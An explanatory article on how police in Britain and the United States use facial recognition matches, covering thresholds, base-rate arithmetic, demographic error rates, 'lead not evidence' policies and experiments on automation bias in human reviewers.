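# Human verification of automated recognition in criminal prosecution

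## How does an automated match reach a prosecutor?

Automated recognition software suggests whose face, fingerprint or voice has been recorded, or what an image shows. Police use it mostly to identify unknown people. An officer has a picture from a crime scene, and the software searches a database of known people for similar faces. For at least 120 years, Scottish police have compared crime-scene pictures with photographs of people they had arrested, according to the *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland. Software made this work much faster. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (2026), a statement from the police inspectorate for England and Wales, describes how officers previously compared images by hand,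 or published them and asked whether anyone knew the face.

Official guidance treats the software as decision support with a human in the loop. Its output informs a decision that a named person must make, and a person must review that output before anyone acts on it. The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) states that the technology "is not automated decision making", because police officers and trained operators always choose whether and how to use a suggested match. White, Towler and colleagues told a committee of the British Parliament in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications* (2021) that Australia's federal government has adopted much the same rule.

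Before a match reaches a prosecutor, it can pass through an operator, who runs the search; an examiner, a trained specialist who compares two images or two prints in detail; and an investigator, the officer who builds the case. One person can hold more than one of these jobs. In fingerprint work, the examiner makes the central comparison. The government's account of a British face search includes no separate examiner, and the operator looks at the results and passes a likely match to the investigator.

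### One face against one, one face against millions

A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison. The software compares the traveller's face with the photograph for the identity the traveller claims, and the result is yes or no. A police search is one-to-many, meaning that the software compares an unknown person's face with every photograph in the database.

The difference matters because each extra photograph is another chance for the software to match a stranger. Let *p* be the probability that the software wrongly accepts a pair of strangers. Over *N* photographs, the expected number of wrong acceptances is *N* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* if the comparisons are independent. For the system that London and South Wales police use to scan crowds, the factsheet gives a worst case of one false alert for every 6,000 people against a list of 10,000 images, or roughly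 one in 60 million for each pair. At the same rate, a search of 16 million photographs for somebody who is not among them would return a stranger nearly one time in four. This is only a rough illustration, since the national database runs different software on different pictures, but it shows how a tiny error rate per pair can become a large one per search.

Police run one-to-many searches at different times. In live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted or missing people that officers have drawn up for that deployment. When the system raises an alert, an officer on the spot decides whether to approach the person, and needs reasonable grounds before making an arrest. In retrospective facial recognition, as it is called in Britain, an officer submits a stored picture after a crime. Some forces also have a phone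 app that lets an officer photograph a person during an encounter and search for their identity.

Error rates for live recognition depend heavily on whether errors are divided by the number of alerts or the number of people scanned. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 10 of the 2,077 alerts from London's live system in 2024–25 were wrong. That is about 0.5% of alerts, but POST gives a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, which makes sense only if the ten errors are divided by everyone the cameras scanned. White and colleagues describe the same problem in assessments of earlier London trials, where one team reported a false-positive rate of 0.1% and another reported 80%.

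Retrospective search matters most for prosecutions. White and colleagues call it the most common use of face recognition in forensic work. It gives the police a suspect's name when they have none, whereas a live alert usually finds someone they were already looking for. The police can then base the rest of the enquiry on the name from the retrospective search.

### The scale of searching

British forces share the Police National Database, which went live in 2011 and gained a face search in 2013. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports the inspectorate's finding that British law enforcement bodies now make more than 300,000 retrospective search requests a year. POST counted 252,798 for 2024. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. The photographs come from custody suites,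 where police photograph each person they detain. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software says that users can search about 19 million photographs, while the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counts over 19 million stored and 16 million searchable by face. The number of people they show is unknown because forces often hold several pictures of one person. A comparable count of searches is hard to find for the United States, where White and colleagues noted in 2021 that police forces kept no records of their face searches and did not audit them, although many were searching.

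### From the camera to the candidate list

Suppose a man robs a shop on camera and none of the staff know him. An investigator watches the footage and picks a frame that shows his face clearly. This image of the unknown person is called the probe. The investigator, who can see the whole recording and knows about the crime, decides whether the frame is good enough to search with and whether the offence justifies a search. In most parts of Scotland a supervisor must approve the request. Police Scotland keeps no record of the requests that supervisors refuse, so nobody can check how strict they are.

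The operator then uploads the probe image. The national database accepts a few file formats and works best when the face looks straight at the camera, which shop cameras seldom capture. Police also choose which database to search. London's police told the data protection regulator that they search their own image system first and the national one only if they find no match, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* (2026).

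No person takes part in the next stage. The software finds the face in the probe and turns it into a template, a list of numbers representing the face's features. It has already done the same for every photograph in the gallery, the database of known people. It compares the probe's template with each template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs, ranked by score, as the candidate list.

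Two settings control that list. *R* is its maximum length, and *T* is the threshold, the score below which the software returns no candidate. The threshold matters most when the robber is not in the gallery, perhaps because no police force has arrested him. With *T* at zero, the software still returns *R* faces, and every one is a false match, meaning a candidate who is not the person in the probe. With a high *T*, it may return nothing, which is the correct result. But a high *T* can also exclude the robber when he is in the gallery and the probe is poor.

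National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) puts numbers on this trade-off for the software behind the British national database, a product of the company Cognitec. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used two rates:

- The true positive identification rate, written TPIR(*N*, *R*, *T*), is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in a gallery of *N* images.
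- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(*N*, *T*), is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that nevertheless return somebody above the threshold.

The gallery held about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, it returned no false positives but found the right person in only 91.9% of searches. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

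These results overstate the software's accuracy in real searches because the test conditions were easier. The probes were mostly sharp photographs of actors, extras and police cadets, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the gallery was about a hundredth the size of the real one. White and colleagues point out that standard tests understate errors in casework, where pictures are worse and databases are often larger.

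After the laboratory's findings reached police in 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. Forces complained, and the council lowered it again before the end of November 2024, according to Biometric Update. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025), report that forces objected because the stricter setting produced fewer potential suspects. The government's *Summary* says that at the operational setting the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. The laboratory measured 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police must be using a more permissive setting than that. The Home Office has since chosen different software, from Idemia, for a planned national matching service. A companion *Summary* (2025) claims that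 this software can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups.

The software computes a similarity score from two images, without accounting for how many other people resemble the robber or whether he is in the gallery. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that the two images show the same person. Scores from different products also cannot be compared directly, so the threshold of 0.6 that some live systems in Britain use cannot be measured against Cognitec's 0.9.

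### From the candidate list to the charge

The operator sees the probe image and up to 50 results with their scores, then decides whether any of the results shows the same person. The operator may conclude that none does. Police Scotland tells its operators to disregard the scores and rely on their own judgment, so that the ranking does not sway them. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found no procedure or standard to make operators' judgments consistent.

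Some candidates are easy to reject. The Commissioner's report mentions that the software may match an older, bald white man with a young Black woman who has a full head of hair, because their facial measurements are close. Strangers who resemble the robber are harder to reject, and a large gallery tends to contain a few.

Scottish figures suggest that most searches end with no match. Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the national database in 2023–24, and the Commissioner's team found evidence of 57 positive matches, about one search in 67. That count could be too high or too low. The force does not track what becomes of its matches, and it had stored a sizeable portion of its custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 at too low a quality for the software to search, so the software could not find some offenders it should have been able to find.

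If the operator picks a candidate, the investigator receives the match and judges whether the candidate looks like the man in the footage. The investigator also needs corroboration from the rest of the case, meaning evidence that links the candidate to the crime and does not derive from the match itself, such as the stolen goods in his flat or a phone record that places him in the street. The investigator may use the footage, the witness statements and anything the police already hold on the candidate, because the match is only an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiry but does not establish identity.

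It is less clear how much of the candidate list the investigator sees. The government's factsheet first describes an operator who assesses the results and passes on a confirmed match, but later says that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess all potential matches. An investigator who looks through the whole list can notice that the fourth face fits better than the first, or that several fit equally well, while one who receives a single face can only agree or disagree with the operator's choice.

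The prosecutor is the last person in the process and the furthest from the search. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service decides on the charge in serious cases and the police decide many minor ones. In Scotland, the decision belongs to the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service. The prosecutor uses the file sent by the police to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conviction and whether a prosecution serves the public interest. The factsheet's only sentence on this stage requires officers to follow the standard procedures for arrest, charge and prosecution. It mentions nothing specific to face searches, such as a duty to tell the prosecutor how long the list was or where the chosen face ranked in it.

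Forces may not keep those details anyway. Inspectors found that forces keep inconsistent records of their searches, according to Biometric Update. Police Scotland stores a successful match with the case papers but, by the Commissioner's account, discards the probe from an unsuccessful search within 48 hours. If an investigator tried two frames of the robber and only the second produced a candidate, the prosecutor might never learn that the first had failed.

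## Why is a match called a lead and not evidence?

Police forces that use facial recognition usually tell officers that a match alone cannot justify an arrest, even if a trained person has reviewed the match and agreed with it. The wording of this instruction varies between forces, which affects how much an officer must find out before acting.

### How police forces word the rule

The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy revised that February, allows investigators to treat a match as a lead but not, by itself, as grounds for a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. Before making an arrest, an investigator must have other evidence that the candidate committed the crime.

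The New York department treats a match as only a lead even after several people have checked it. The officer who runs the search compares each candidate with the probe feature by feature, including the ears, the hairline and any scars or tattoos. Other trained officers review the result, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. The investigator then receives a report containing the probe and a notice that the match does not amount to probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States.

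The investigator must also run a background check to corroborate the match. The value of the check depends on what it finds. An earlier arrest does not support the match, because New York's gallery holds only arrest and parole photographs, so every candidate the software could return has been arrested before.

Police in Orlando, Florida, have a looser rule than New York's. Right on Crime, an American campaign for criminal justice reform, reproduces it in an article on wrongful arrests. Orlando officers may treat a result only as an investigative lead, not as a positive identification or probable cause, and must base any action on "the agency's own identity determination". An officer could arguably satisfy that by looking at the two photographs and deciding that they show the same man. New York's wording rules this out because it requires evidence from outside the comparison.

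British police distinguish intelligence, which directs an enquiry, from evidence, which can prove something in court. The government's *Summary* describes search results from the national database as intelligence and "not evidential". It says users and investigators must always seek corroboration before taking "operational or investigative decisions". Read literally, this rule is stricter than New York's and hard to obey, because choosing to look into a candidate is already an investigative decision.

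A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of British officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update. According to extracts from the inspectorate's report in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, experienced investigators generally understood the need to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often did not. The less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search.

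### Why most candidates can be wrong

The technical case for the rule starts with the size of the gallery. Take the man who robbed the shop, and assume the following round numbers, which do not describe any real system:

- The gallery holds 10 million people, with one photograph each.
- The probability that the robber is in the gallery is 0.5.
- If he is there, the software returns him with probability 0.9.
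- The software wrongly returns one stranger in every million comparisons.

A search makes 10 million comparisons, so it should return about 10 strangers. It should return the robber 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 times on average. Over many such searches, about 4% of candidates are the right person (0.45 / (0.45 + 10)).

If the software wrongly returned only one stranger in every 100 million comparisons and everything else stayed the same, a search would return an average of 0.1 strangers and 0.45 robbers. About 82% of the candidates would then be right.

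In general, with *N* people in the gallery, a false match rate of *f* per comparison, a probability *π* that the offender is in the gallery and a probability *h* that the software returns him if he is, the share of candidates who are right is *πh* / (*πh* + *Nf*). Each of the four inputs can change the answer a lot:

| People in gallery | Chance the robber is in it | Chance of returning him if present | False match rate | Expected strangers | Share of candidates who are right |
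|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 4% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 47% |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 60% |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 82% |

The screen shows similar-looking faces and their scores in all of these situations, so an operator cannot tell from it which one applies. An investigator who receives a single face from the operator has even less information. Usually nobody knows the chance that the offender is in the gallery, and 0.5 may be too high. Police Scotland's count of about one positive match in 67 searches would fit a much lower figure, although poor images probably explain part of the low rate.

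Software with an error rate of one in a million can produce matches that are wrong 96% of the time because the gallery is so large. In the first version of the example, the software is 900,000 times more likely to return the robber than to return any particular stranger, because 0.9 divided by one in a million is 900,000. But before the search, the chance that any particular person in the gallery is the robber is only one in 20 million. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new information, multiplies the prior odds by 900,000. This gives odds of 900,000 / 20 million = 0.045, or about 1 to 22, which is the same 4%.

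The same calculation also shows the effect of corroboration. Suppose phone records place the candidate in the street at the time of the robbery, and that they would always do so for the robber but for only one innocent candidate in a thousand. The records multiply the odds that the candidate is the robber by 1,000, from 0.045 to 45, which raises the probability from 4% to about 98%.

A shop assistant's opinion that the candidate looks like the robber adds much less, because the software chose the candidate for that resemblance. If the assistant would pick out the real robber every time and an innocent lookalike half the time, the odds that the candidate is the robber only double, to a probability of about 8%. Corroboration therefore has to come from something other than the match.

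An operator's comparison of the faces has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that having a person confirm the results is not a sufficient safeguard, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on the difficult cases.

### What a similarity score measures

Right on Crime describes the arrest of Robert Dillon, a Florida man accused of trying to lure a child, after software produced a "93% match" to his photograph. The authorities eventually dropped the charges. A reader might reasonably take "93% match" to mean a 93% chance that police had the right man.

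A score of 98 would mean a 98% chance that the match is correct only if 98 of every 100 candidates with that score were the right person. That share changes with the gallery, as the worked example shows. Some products report a confidence level for each match, but the Federation of American Scientists cautions that it may not correspond to the true probability.

Some scoring scales are less likely than others to be misread as probabilities. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the software that is due to replace Britain's current system. Two pictures of the same person scored between 3,981 and 18,922. When the person was not in the gallery, the best-scoring stranger got between 1,077 and 3,051. Scores in the thousands are unlikely to be mistaken for percentages, but the current software, from Cognitec,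 uses thresholds such as 0.7 and 0.8, which look much more like probabilities. At a threshold of 0.7, nearly a third of its searches for people who were not in the gallery returned at least one person.

Police forces that use live recognition also score matches on different scales. South Wales Police uses a threshold of 0.64, and an officer who wants to lower it must fully explain why. Essex Police has used a threshold of 55 with software from a different company, Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

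### How accurate is the software on good pictures?

The best current facial recognition software is very accurate on good pictures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known public comparison of products. In February 2026, The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reported that the 16 leading algorithms each missed fewer than 1% of the people they should have found when the false positive rate was held at 0.3%.

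If the 0.3% is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody, and half of all searches are for people in the gallery, then over 99% of the searches that return a candidate are for someone in the gallery. The first version of the worked example is therefore much too pessimistic for such software, and a match at that standard would be strong information about identity. But the figure applies only to the threshold and kinds of picture used in the test. Police can choose a looser threshold, and they often have worse pictures.

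Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software at five thresholds. The table shows the results, with false positives for everyone and for particular groups as a share of searches for people who were not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
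| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 finds only 2.4 more people in every 100, while false positives rise from one search in 500 to about one in three. At 0.80, the false positive rate is 2.7%. If false matches grow in proportion to the gallery, a search at that threshold against 18 million photographs, 100 times as many as in the test, would return nearly three strangers. With an even chance that the offender is in the database, about 15% of the candidates would be right, compared with about 70% at a threshold of 0.85. These are rough extrapolations, because the laboratory balanced its gallery by ethnicity and sex and the national database is not balanced, but they suggest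 that the worked example is plausible for the software British police use now.

Cognitec defends its software by saying that police run an old version. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company's marketing manager says that upgrades since version 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The current version is 5.9. The manager may well be right, but the claim is the vendor's own, and the upgrades do not help people whose photographs the police search with version 5.5.

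### Who gets the false matches

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for people aged 42 and over. Missed matches followed a different pattern. At the strict threshold of 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. In the test, the software was most likely to miss Black people at the strict threshold and most likely to return a stranger for them at the loose one.

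These rates come from a fairly small sample. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women, and the 9.9% figure for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Their true rate could easily be 5% or 15%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the 0.4% for Black men.

A false match harms an innocent person in the gallery, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. The groups most exposed therefore depend partly on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated which groups would be falsely ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. When the probes contained equal numbers from each group, 37% of the false top candidates were Black women. When the laboratory weighted the probes to resemble police arrests, this fell to 9%, while 29% were White men. It concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than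 bias in the software.

This conclusion is correct about totals, but it can hide the risk to individuals. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women account for about 1% of arrests and White men for about 69%. So Black women's share of the false candidates was nine times their share of arrests, while White men's share was less than half of theirs.

The Idemia software did much better on the same volunteers. With any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, it found the right person in every search and never returned a stranger, so its accuracy did not differ between groups. However, a different set of pictures would have given a different range, because the limits came from the highest score for a stranger in this test, 3,051, and the lowest for a true match, 3,981.

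Zero errors in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery is compatible, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, with an error rate of up to about one search in 1,300. Against a gallery 100 times larger, the rate could be as high as 7%. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest because the searches reuse pictures of the same 401 people.

Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the software returned a stranger in 5.0% of searches for people who were not in the database. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men. The ethnic differences at this threshold were not statistically significant, but the difference between younger and older people was. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. The Home Office's claim that the software can run without significant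 variation therefore applies only to particular settings. The government's second *Summary* states that police may later change the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy".

### What police did with the threshold

The National Police Chiefs' Council had already changed the Cognitec setting twice in 2024. According to its documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council accepted that the change had significantly reduced bias, but reported a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

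The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost candidates were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about seven true matches in every 100, but police lost three quarters of their results. True matches may score lower with real crime-scene pictures, so that the stricter setting removed many of them. Many of the earlier candidates may also have been the wrong people. Both probably contributed, but the council would need to know what happened to each candidate to work out how much each did.

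The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. If the government's claim of a true match in over 99% of searches comes from the laboratory's table, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, the false positive rate was at least 2.7% overall and about 10% for Black women.

Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that this raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The police have a reasonable answer if a match really is only a lead, because an extra wrong candidate then takes up some of an investigator's time, while a missed offender may go free. The Home Office relies on this argument when it points to the trained officers who review every result.

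However, the argument depends on officers obeying the rule. If an officer arrests the first plausible face, a loose threshold can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

### What a poor picture does

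All these figures come from good pictures, but the British testers still had to recheck 28 probes with odd results, including some where a small second face in the background had caused a false match. The software let them mark the eyes by hand and repeat the search. An operator with a long queue of requests might not notice the problem.

A blurred or dark picture contains less information about the face, which lowers its similarity score against other pictures of the same person. In a test of the Idemia software, the lowest score for a true match was 930 points above the highest score for a stranger, which was 3,051. If a poor picture of the robber lowers his score below 3,051, any threshold low enough to return him would also return at least one stranger from the test.

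If the operator then keeps the threshold, the software may miss the robber. In the worked example, if the chance of returning him falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at the strict setting, the share of correct candidates drops from 82% to 60%. Lowering the threshold may return him, but it also returns more strangers. If the false match rate rises to one in a million, only 4% of candidates are correct, even though the software again returns the robber nine times in ten when he is there. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures for this reason.

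There is no good public figure for how much accuracy facial recognition loses on real crime-scene pictures. The Federation of American Scientists reports an error rate of about one in 1,000 in NIST's evaluations, depending on conditions, but describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. British inspectors found that results were less reliable when pictures were blurred or showed several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of facial recognition arrest risks*, which summarises a Guardian report.

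A person checking the match has to work from the same poor picture the software used. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in the United States for an assault he did not commit, after software returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded man whose face was partly hidden. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that nobody could have expected a reliable identification from that picture.

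New York's policy tries to keep unsuitable pictures out of the search. The officer who runs the software chooses the probe image from those the investigator submits. If none is suitable, the officer tells the investigator, who may send others. The officer may crop or rotate the picture and correct its brightness, but may not edit it in a way that changes the face, because any added detail would come from the editor rather than the suspect. The policy lets that officer decide when a picture is too poor to search.

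## Why do people trust the software too much?

A human check is useful only if the checker will disagree with the software when the software is wrong. Psychologists test this by showing people the same faces with different verdicts, scores or details about the person pictured. If people's answers change, the added information must have caused it.

### What over-trust means

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Much of the early research on it concerned aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), an experiment on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and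 omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine missed it.

In the shop robbery, an operator who puts forward a stranger because he tops the candidate list makes a commission error. Suppose instead that the robber is in the gallery, but the blurred frame keeps his score below the threshold and the search returns no candidates. An investigator who takes the empty list as proof that police have never photographed the robber, and so rules out a known local thief, makes an omission error. Omission errors are harder to discover afterwards, especially where a force discards the probes from unsuccessful searches, as Police Scotland does.

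Automation complacency means checking a machine's results less carefully because they are usually right. It can lead to the same mistakes as automation bias, but for a different reason. An operator with automation bias might study two faces for ten minutes and still go by the software's score, while a complacent operator barely looks at the faces.

Contextual bias comes from irrelevant information about the case. For example, an operator who reads that a candidate has robbery convictions may see the two faces as more alike.

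People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output when they would do better to follow it, which researchers call disuse. Participants in some of the experiments below trusted the software too much on some faces and too little on others.

### How well people match strangers

Most people easily recognise faces they know but do worse with strangers, though they may expect to do equally well. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, put average accuracy at about 70–80% on tests of whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person. Guessing would score 50% on most of these tests. In studies, passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people.

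Specialists do better as a group. Mueller and colleagues name professional facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, as reliably strong performers. But *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites studies in which professional examiners got about 30% of simulated searches wrong, even with better pictures than police usually have. Training may not help much. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 12 studies that found no overall improvement from the training facial reviewers receive.

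An operator who is right three times out of four about whether two faces match has good reason to defer to software that is right far more often. Deferring becomes a problem when the police count the operator's agreement as a second opinion. If the operator could not tell the faces apart and went along with the software, the police still have only the software's opinion.

The software's mistakes are also hard for people to catch, because a false match is usually a lookalike. Mueller and colleagues asked 111 people to rate how similar the two faces in each of 160 pairs looked, and compared the ratings with a face recognition system's scores. The correlation was 0.54 for pairs that showed the same person. It was 0.43 for pairs of strangers, which was not statistically significant because there were only 16 such pairs. People's ratings and the software's scores differ somewhat, but they are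 similar enough that a stranger with a high score will often look like a match to the operator.

### A verdict beside the faces

Staff at automatic passport gates see the software's decision before they make their own. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this with students at the University of Kent. Each student judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed one person twice and 15 showed two similar-looking people. Every pair had a label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%.

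The researchers told 30 students to ignore the labels because some were wrong. They told another 30 that most labels were right but some were not, and to therefore check each pair carefully before deciding. This second instruction is close to what police forces tell their operators. The table shows how often the students were correct.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
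|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the labels | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the labels | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who tried to ignore the labels were still 8 or 9 points less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was right. For students who tried to check the labels, the gap was about 20 points. The difference between the two groups on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is uncertain whether checking made people more suggestible than ignoring, but it did not protect them from wrong labels.

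In the group that checked, a correct label on a pair of strangers improved accuracy by one point compared with no label, while a wrong label reduced it by 21. Labels would therefore have to be right about 95% of the time (21/22) to improve accuracy on these pairs. This estimate is rough because each student saw only three wrongly labelled pairs of strangers. But most of an operator's work with a candidate list is rejecting strangers, and the software has already selected every face on the list as a possible match.

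### Does it matter that the verdict comes from a computer?

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet of 12 difficult pairs of faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certainty that the pictures showed different people to certainty that they showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The researchers told another group that a computer had already judged each pair, and a third that a person had. The verdicts were in fact arbitrary, and for each pair, half of the volunteers in these two groups saw "same" and half saw "different". The researchers excluded from the analysis 33 volunteers who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces.

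| Verdict shown | Same-person pairs accepted | Pairs of strangers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

The arbitrary verdicts helped about as often as they hurt, so overall accuracy barely changed. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed their effect.

Verdicts from a computer and from a person influenced the volunteers about equally. Volunteers accepted two different people as the same person more often after a "same" verdict than after a "different" one, by 8.7 percentage points when the verdict came from a computer and 8.3 when it came from a person. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. In a police search, an investigator who receives one face from the operator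 sees a human verdict of "same". These results suggest that this verdict would influence the investigator about as much as the software's verdict influenced the operator.

Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out what the verdicts changed. The theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Let TPR be the share of same-person pairs that people accept and FPR the share of pairs of strangers that they accept. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion *p* of the values below it. Then:

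- Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR). A higher value means that people are better at telling matches from strangers.
- The criterion is *c* = −½ [*z*(TPR) + *z*(FPR)]. A lower value means that people need less resemblance before they answer "same".

The volunteers told the faces apart about equally well in every condition, but a "same" verdict lowered the amount of resemblance they required to call two faces the same. Sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" verdict, 1.38 with a "different" verdict and 1.39 with no verdict, and the margins of error overlapped. The criterion *c*, which is higher when people require more resemblance, was about 0.05 with a "same" verdict (calculated from *z*(0.72) ≈ 0.58 and *z*(0.25) ≈ −0.67), 0.27 with a "different" verdict and 0.16 with no verdict.

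Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, the labels should have made people worse at distinguishing matches from mismatches, and it might help to tell people to look harder. Howard and colleagues found no such drop in sensitivity, so their volunteers were apparently already looking at the faces. However, these volunteers had not learned from experience that the verdicts were reliable, and people may pay less attention after a long run of correct answers.

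Ratings in this experiment moved by a modest average of 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers also describe the shift as one full step, but this applies only near the middle of the scale, where people were unsure.

Even a modest shift adds up when most candidates are strangers. In the first version of the earlier worked example, each search returned an average of 10 strangers and 0.45 robbers. Suppose an operator judges each face separately and accepts faces at the rates in the table. The operator would accept about 0.6 more strangers and about 0.01 more robbers per search with a "same" verdict than with no verdict.

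### What happens when the software is usually right?

Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment aimed to build trust before testing it. Another 30 students saw no wrong labels on the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 the researchers told them after each answer whether it was correct. Wrong labels appeared only among the last 70 pairs, where accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs.

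Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring complacency, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The last block contained only one wrongly labelled pair of strangers per student, so the accuracy figure for those pairs, one side of the 39-point gap, is based on 30 answers. These students were significantly less accurate on wrongly labelled pairs than the students who ignored the labels, but not significantly less accurate than those who checked them. The design also leaves unclear whether the students looked less carefully or gave the label more weight.

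Rare errors are hard to spot even without software. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of all pairs were mismatched, compared with a quarter when 50% were.

Mueller and colleagues then tested rare mismatches together with a real, highly accurate system. They recruited people living in London and showed them 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of which were mismatches. They told participants that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the software had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The software made no errors on these 160 pairs. Participants judged each pair first without the software's output and then with it. A group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match, and a group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

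The software improved both groups' results by a similar amount. It was right about every pair, but no participant was, because they overruled it fairly often, even after learning how accurate it was. Their answers to ten questions about trust in AI did not predict how closely they followed the software. People who did better alone also gained a larger share of the improvement available to them.

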